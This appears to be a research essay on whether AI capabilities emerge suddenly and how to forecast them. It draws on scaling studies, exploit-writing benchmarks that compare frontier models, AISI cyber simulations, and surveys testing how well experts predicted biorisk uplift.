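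If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, many jumps hide gradual improvement that testers could have measured. But an attack may be all-or-nothing. Somebody who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, however the attempt is scored. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, writing that in many practical settings "the metric of primary interest may be fundamentally discontinuous".

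The gradual improvement helps only if somebody measures it and knows how much is enough. A model that completes 80% of steps will finish a 5-step task a third of the time and a 100-step task almost never, so testers who don't know how long the task is can't tell whether the model is close. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem on six tasks where small models scored no better than chance. The probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer was already improving, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use it to predict the size at which scores would rise.

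Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no marks, so a tiny improvement can turn a fail into a pass. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) removed this effect by measuring the probability itself. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the probability still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and a test of common sense. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer's own paper reported that 8% of the sets of problems with the sharpest jumps remained emergent.

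Some of the jump on MMLU may come from models learning to answer in the required format. A model that has learned the subject but replies with an essay instead of an answer letter such as "B" scores zero. This is an elicitation problem, which a few worked examples or a little further training may solve. A sudden rise in scores can therefore reveal knowledge that smaller models already had.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another sceptical explanation. Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt). If they are right, a few general skills may explain many abilities that seem to appear suddenly, and testers could track those skills. But a dangerous ability would be just as dangerous if it came from memory and good examples.

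Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. The review says it is still unclear which jumps come from real changes inside the model.

### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't distinguish the effect of size from luck. A model begins training as a set of random numbers, which depend on a value called a seed. Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their seeds.

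In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that could not. As size increased, the share of models that succeeded grew gradually. But the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success, which is roughly what a researcher who trains only one model of each size would see. In a similar experiment on counting, one random seed produced a sudden jump in performance as models grew, and another produced an almost straight line.

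Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an existing language model, replaced the weights in its final parts with random numbers, and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the version with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format, while the others scored 25% or more. With the same mixture, all copies of the version with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or better. The split among the smaller copies remained when the researchers used a continuous measure instead of marking answers right or wrong, so scoring alone had not created it.

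This weakens any claim based on a single model, because a failure might be partly bad luck. Suppose 20% of training runs at a certain size produce some ability. A single model of that size will probably lack it, but if ten companies each train one independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one model will have it. Luck matters less for larger models, most of which succeed, and for very small ones, which all fail. It matters most at sizes in between, where people are most likely to disagree about whether a model has the ability.

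Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

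When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one, changed at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first copy that could do the task and put them into the copy just before it. Changing 16 heads was enough to recover most of the ability, so the earlier copy apparently lacked little besides these patterns. They found similar results on three other tasks, including one that involved identifying which person in a sentence received something.

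The researchers then trained tiny models only on artificial puzzles, and these also went through long periods of no progress followed by sudden improvements. When they steered a model's attention to the right places, it learned smoothly and almost at once. Abrupt learning can therefore happen even when a developer is training a model for exactly that ability.

These experiments are good evidence that some jumps are real changes in the model. They also suggest that a model can fail completely while missing only one component. This doesn't give attackers a shortcut, because Baherwani and colleagues could supply the missing patterns only by copying them from a model that already had the ability.

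### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If a model shows no sign of an ability, its ordinary scores give nothing to extrapolate from. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of a task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models succeed at the task, and the more examples they see, the weaker they can be. The researchers measured how much stronger a model had to be to start succeeding as they reduced the number of examples, then extended that curve to the handful a user might put in a prompt.

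Their formula for the starting point is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and E is the loss at which a model begins to do better than chance. The researchers find k, α and C by fitting the curve to their results. A model whose loss is above E should fail, and one whose loss is below it should improve steadily as the loss falls.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights. These copies did little or no better than chance on four standard tests. The formula's predictions were accurate on all four tests for models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, which had begun to succeed at them. They also left out the stronger copies to measure how far ahead the method could predict. It could predict success on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to succeed. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics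 problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common sense.

Amodei's 2023 estimates imply that a system's power grows between about 6 and 20 times a year. At those rates, a fourfold lead would give about six to nine months' notice, and a twofold lead about three to five months. This conversion is rough, but even a few months would help a company prepare safeguards. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had made forecasts with a thousandfold lead, though only for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show.

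The reported figures may also overstate how far ahead the method works. Snell and colleagues counted the earliest prediction that turned out to be right, which they could identify only because they knew the outcome. On the mathematics problems, an early prediction succeeded but a later one narrowly missed. A company forecasting a new ability would not know which of its predictions to trust.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, solving difficult coding problems. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of them. The formula predicted that a model trained the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but the researchers had no such model to check this against.

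Forecasting a dangerous ability this way would require examples of the dangerous task, often a few hundred. For cyber attacks, testers could use security puzzles. For biological weapons, the examples might be hazardous, so testers would have to use a proxy task and assume that the ability to do it appears at about the same time as the dangerous ability. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss may help with such forecasts, because Snell's results suggest that a somewhat stronger model may have all the abilities of a retrained one without any retraining.

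Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when during training a model will develop induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it in the same way. Howe trained 30 very small, two-layer models on an artificial language and watched for an attention pattern that usually forms before induction does. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, about 975 steps after the pattern. Watching the loss gave only about 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

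Howe used half the models to set prediction intervals 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within the interval in all 15 of the other models. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals were also right for all 10 models with a different design and 9 of 10 trained on a new language. The rule failed when Howe changed the speed of training, because the delay between the pattern and the ability more than doubled. Howe then replaced it with a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the pattern appears. The new rule was right in all 5 new runs, but 5 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

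To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. Ten of them were trained on a language designed to make the attention pattern useful for something else. The pattern appeared in all ten, so the alarm was wrong every time. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour. A real monitor would need similar checks, but a company that trains one frontier model at a time has no comparable model with the ability deliberately blocked.

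Howe worked alone with a single graphics card and recorded predictions in a public repository rather than with an independent body, so the results would be worth replicating. The paper lists use on frontier models as "not established". Most abilities that people worry about lack the well-understood warning sign that induction has.

### From small models to frontier ones

GPT-3, a 2020 model, has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in Baherwani's study. Snell's confirmed forecasts only cover models with up to 13 billion weights. The tasks in these studies are also far simpler than helping with an attack, which may require a model to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes over many hours.

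The arithmetic of multi-step tasks applies to models of any size, as long as its assumptions roughly hold. The experiments on luck and attention show that sudden jumps can be real, and the same mechanisms could operate in larger models. But they don't show how often a frontier model will gain a dangerous ability suddenly, or at what size. The lead times are the least likely results to carry over. Snell and colleagues compared models that differed only in size and amount of training data, and they warn that their formula may not hold for models with a different design or training method. Successive frontier models often differ in both. Developers also improve them through further training and better scaffolds, which the loss from initial training doesn't capture.

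We also don't know whether combining many skills makes progress smoother or more abrupt. If every skill that an attack requires improves a little with each generation, testers who score the steps separately should notice the danger growing. But a model that completes 19 of 20 steps with 99% reliability each, and can't do the last one at all, will fail every time. If its successor can do that step with 90% reliability, the success rate will jump from zero to 74%. Something like this may have happened with frontier models' ability to write working exploits for software flaws, which rose sharply between generations, as the next section describes. Testers therefore need to know how many steps a model fails at, which ones they are, and whether a person or another tool could do them instead.

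## Successive frontier models and the warning they gave

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could misuse. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw, for example to run an attacker's programs on someone else's computer. People who find vulnerabilities cannot always write exploits for them, and the same was true of Anthropic's best public model in early 2026.

That March, Anthropic described two weeks of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic then tested whether the model could write exploits for them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage.

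On 7 April, Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran the Firefox test as a benchmark. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times.

### Two exploits, then 181

The March claim was correct about Opus 4.6. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, two successes put a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the model's success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of 250 attempts. Bad luck in the first test cannot explain a gap that large, but the gap does not contradict the 2% bound, which applied only to Opus 4.6.

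The number 181 is easy to misread, though, because Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6 but could exploit only a somewhat wider range of flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company sorted the crashes Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the model started from. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that with those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress. Altogether it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

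Both tests also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when one part of the browser goes wrong, so the 181 exploits would not have let a website take over an ordinary user's computer. Mozilla told Axios (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026) that an attacker would have had to combine the flaws Opus 4.6 found with others. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview did get past such barriers in other work. But they withheld most of the details because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed when they wrote, so outsiders could check little of this.

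Anthropic itself warned in the same March post that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to "last very long". It may have had good reason to think so, because its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Anthropic has not said how much it knew in early March about that version's skill at writing exploits. But the post described a model that was no longer the company's best. Even an accurate claim about what a released model cannot do may therefore already be out of date, as a guide to what AI can do, when the company publishes it.

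### An ability that nobody trained for

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also sees cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute*.

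If Anthropic's account is right, a developer cannot avoid a dangerous ability just by not aiming for it. Writing exploits and fixing bugs both require reading code closely, trying things, noticing what went wrong and persisting for hours. A company that improves its model for paying customers will therefore probably also improve it for attackers.

The ability was emergent in the sense that nobody planned it, but Anthropic had predicted in March that some model would soon have it. The words "not explicitly" are also consistent with the training data containing relevant material. Public writing about old exploits is plentiful, and Anthropic has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check how much the model learned from such writing.

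Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing its product as startlingly capable. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents companies publish with new models as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and uses the claims about Mythos as an example. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for tests that people outside the company designed or checked.

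### Sixteen steps towards an exploit

A pass-or-fail test would miss gradual progress towards writing an exploit, so it could not show whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump from Opus 4.6, which had barely managed one two months earlier. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 steps, each of which a program can check. It tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and left V8's normal defences on, including its own sandbox. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

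The table groups the steps into stages and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage at least once.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
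| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Smaller and cheaper models could therefore do part of the work of exploiting a flaw. Sonnet 4.6 gained some control on a quarter of the flaws. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code by exploiting one flaw when Lee and Brumley replaced their plain scaffold with OpenAI's. On a pass-or-fail test with the plain scaffold, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero.

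Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6, which was not among the models in the paper. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that only models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress inside the sandbox. In a second round, the scaffold occasionally prompted the models to keep going or wrap up. Over both rounds, Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code.

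Most of the difference between models comes from a single stage, escaping the sandbox. Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws but never escaped. GPT-5.5 escaped on 2 of 13. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35, and on 18 of those 21 it went on to complete the attack. This resembles the earlier example of a model that can do every step of a task except one.

A test like this could have warned people in February that models were partway there and that one barrier was holding them back. It would have been less useful for predicting when a model would get past that barrier. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, yet only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox. Human experts also had trouble judging how close models were. Lee and another specialist had once discussed a particular way of exploiting one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos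 Preview made it work.

In any case, the warning came too late, because Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May, more than five weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when they released it.

Anthropic's own graded test scored, from 1 to 5, the worst crash a model could cause at each of about 7,000 places in open-source software. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 caused many crashes at levels 1 and 2, but only one each at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control, on ten targets. The older models' results mostly stopped at level 2 and gave little sign that the next model would reach level 5.

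### From 15 tasks to 157

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, covering 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. A model had one two-hour attempt at each flaw. The researchers first ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Succeeded using any flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
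|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |

The size of the jump depends on the comparison. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, but only about six times as often if we count successes with any flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 falls between the two, so the industry as a whole moved less abruptly than Anthropic did. With defences on, Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 45, which is still only 5% of them. This comparison may matter most to someone running a real system.

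Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found from its attempts that it often concluded early on that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped, so its low score may understate what it could do with a prompt that made it continue. There is less reason to think that Opus 4.6's score understates its ability. With six hours allowed per task, it made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. More time would not have helped Opus 4.6 much, though a better scaffold might have.

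The researchers tested the models with the companies' filters off, and a model that can write an exploit under those conditions may not write one for a customer. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task under the default prompt.

Neither benchmark is entirely independent of Anthropic. The company ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Academics designed ExploitGym with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped run its own two key models. AI judges decided whether each ExploitGym success had used the intended flaw. For most models, there were two judges from different companies, and a person decided when they disagreed, but Claude was the only judge for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

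The accounts of ExploitGym also disagree about whether every model received identical prompts. Cheng and colleagues say they did, whereas Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The file could have helped, but it seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, especially since ExploitBench found a large gap when every model received the same prompts.

### A simulated network and a faster trend

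AISI, which is part of the British government, ran its own tests, including the 32-step simulated attack on a company network mentioned earlier. AISI thinks this attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

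Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching it. This caution was wise, since a newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

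Nobody was defending these networks, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It was confident only that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks it already had access to.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI does not know whether this is the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

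The trend gave some warning, but models improved faster than it implied. Someone using the February estimate would have expected models in April to manage tasks about a third longer than those they could manage two months earlier. That forecast was right about the direction and much more useful than assuming no progress, but a company that timed its safeguards by it would still have been late.

Sometimes a new model continues a trend that was already steep. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, and added up how much each model could steal in simulation. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview's total of $35 million fits the faster trend. The test has only 12 contracts, so the total depends heavily on a few large ones. Mythos Preview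 exploited all 12, so this version of the test can measure little further progress.

### On trend and off it

In May 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart of the tasks that models can complete, and many people reacted with alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that they were reading too much into the chart. He also relied on a comparison by the writer Ramez Naam, who used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many test scores. Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public scale and found Mythos Preview roughly on trend with GPT-5.4.

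Anthropic had reached a different conclusion with its own version of the index. It found that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where it placed the start of the change. It acknowledged that Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain, because few of the tests were hard enough to challenge the model, and that choosing different tests could change the result.

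Both findings may be right, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while Naam's comparison also included OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had been ahead, part of Anthropic's leap could have been catching up. GPT-5.4 scored well above Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, which fits this explanation.

Even if Marcus is right about general ability, we can infer little from that about exploits. Suppose an index is the average of 50 tests, and a model's score on one of them rises from 1% to 72%. That raises the average by only 1.4 points, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary gains on the other 49. (Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but a single test can have a similarly small effect.) Ganguli and colleagues described the same contrast between average loss and particular abilities. A claim that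 AI can't do something is about a particular ability, so a steady index cannot support that claim for the next model.

By the same reasoning, a leap in one dangerous skill is weak evidence of a leap in another. The Firefox results were no evidence that Mythos Preview had also become ten times as useful for making a virus. Anthropic judged that the model was more capable than its predecessors but that its risk profile for known biological and chemical weapons was "effectively similar". That is the company's own judgement, based partly on tests that have saturated.

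Scores also rise rapidly from near zero on tests unrelated to security. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 30%. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard scaffold, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

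Progress looks roughly steady if each score is converted to odds, the percentage a model scored divided by the percentage it missed. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so they roughly tripled every month. In percentage points, the same progress seems to speed up sharply, with a gain of 30 points in the first four months and 33 more in the next six weeks. Three scores from two companies' models cannot establish a trend, and nobody could have drawn this one in March from a single score. They do illustrate how steady progress can look negligible at first and then sudden.

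People remember the Firefox exploits and ARC-AGI-3 because the scores changed so fast. To find out how often a new model passes a test that its predecessor failed only months earlier, researchers would need to choose a list of failed tests in advance, give them to every new frontier model with the same scaffold and effort, and report both the failures and the passes.

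## Expert judgement and gut feeling against measurement

Until somebody keeps a record like that, people will keep asking experts. A virologist who spent months learning to keep cells alive may be sure that no chatbot can teach the skill. A programmer who saw a model botch a simple request last week may be sure that it could never break into a power grid. These opinions are evidence if people with similar experience tend to be right about similar questions.

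The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert intuition goes wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied how well it can work. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they mostly agreed. They conclude that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert has had a chance to learn those signs. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

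Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman's own early work met neither condition well. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

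### Do the conditions hold for AI?

They hold for some of the judgements that go into "AI can't do that". A virologist who reads a model's laboratory plan and says it will fail has probably seen many similar plans fail. A programmer who uses a model every day finds out within minutes whether its code works, and soon learns what it gets wrong. But much of what the programmer learns may stop being true when the next model comes out. Someone who learned in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could barely write a browser exploit, and expected the same of Mythos Preview in April, would have been badly wrong.

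Learning what a novice could do with a model's help is harder, because hardly anyone has watched novices try. Nobody can learn from repeated experience how likely an AI-assisted catastrophe is. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a deadly man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without such an epidemic is slightly more likely if the first expert is right (99.7% against 98.5%), but it would take almost 250 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the first expert by 20 to 1.

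Measurement is usually more accurate than intuition when there are many past outcomes to learn from. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, such as predictions of whether students would do well or patients would relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had. In a later study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same evidence.

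Nobody can build a formula like that for catastrophic attacks with AI, because there are no past cases to fit it to. Testers can measure a model's score on a proxy task, but somebody still has to judge how much that score matters. Experts can also misjudge the measurements themselves. In 1971, Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition instead of calculation. Anyone reassured by an uplift trial with 25 people in each group may be making a similar mistake.

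### A test result that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a man-made epidemic that kills over 100,000 people (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of 13 possible AI abilities that the experts considered.

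The median respondent expected models to reach that level only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to give the test to teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of five teams by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, which involved long written answers about biological threats. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, yet the median forecast for a test in their own field was more than five years too late.

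The experts might reasonably put the risk below 1.5% now. When they imagined a model that could match the virologists by early 2026, they may have imagined AI advancing quickly in every respect, including some that matter more for an attack. If a model passes the test and little else changes, the risk may rise by less. The institute's next survey, described below, gives some support for this. It took place after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, though, because the respondents were mostly or entirely different people and that survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

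The experts also thought the danger depended on more than the models. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. That estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards that were hard to get round and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

### Twenty-one expected, four completed

For the second survey, the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial of novices. The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

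| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The forecast of 27% for the group with models would have meant about 21 completions, but there were four. The forecast of 12% for the internet group was much closer, since five completions among 76 people are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%.

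The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, did worst. The groups were small, and the differences between their forecasts were not statistically significant. But Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions whose answers had since become known. The 15 most accurate were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts, with none of the 17 virologists among them. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of no virologist making the top 15 would be about 1.5%.

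The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Much of their skill is tacit, so they may no longer notice it, much as the nurses couldn't at first explain how they recognised an infection. This is only a guess, but if it is right, experts could be among the worst people at predicting whether novices can do a task.

The virologists were furthest off on how many people would succeed, but closest on the relative benefit from models. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample, though dividing one median by another only roughly captures what individuals thought. The observed ratio was 0.79, and the trial's researchers later estimated about 1.3 for the core tasks. The trial was too small to exclude even a ratio of 2.25, but it does make the predicted gain of 15 percentage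 points very unlikely.

### Predicting a score and predicting what people achieve

Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how soon a model would do well on a test, while those in the second overestimated how many people would succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. These errors are compatible because, as the trials showed, a model that answers written questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Even an accurate forecast of models' test scores may therefore be a poor basis for predicting what novices would achieve.

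Correcting one kind of forecast may make the other worse. Someone who learned in July 2025 that models had matched the virologists years earlier than forecast might reasonably have started to expect more from AI. Raising their forecast for Active Site's trial as a result would have made it less accurate. Some of the 77 forecasters may have done this, since the institute surveyed them after publishing its first study. Two surveys are too few to show that experts always underestimate test scores or always overestimate what people do with models, but they are a good reason to ask which of the two an expert is talking about.

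Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on more general tests, as they did in virology. Parry and colleagues mention in passing that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The institute wrote in a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Developers can be surprised too. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, and that its staff had seen signs of abilities they had expected to appear later.

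An expert's claim that no model will soon pass some written or automated test therefore deserves less weight than it did a few years ago. Forecasters may get better at such predictions, because test results arrive every few months and provide the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, but they won't get the same practice at predicting attacks.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second round of questions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major man-made outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given that novices with models had succeeded about a fifth as often as the forecasters had predicted. This is reasonable if they thought the risk depended on many things besides novices' laboratory skill. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% when they imagined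 a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group. Agreement reached that way is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered separately.

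### Sixteen members of staff

AI companies also use expert judgement to decide how to treat a new model. One well-documented case is about automating research, but a company could judge in the same way whether a model helps people make weapons. Anthropic's policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. In one, it used an experimental scaffold to make a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast.

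Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

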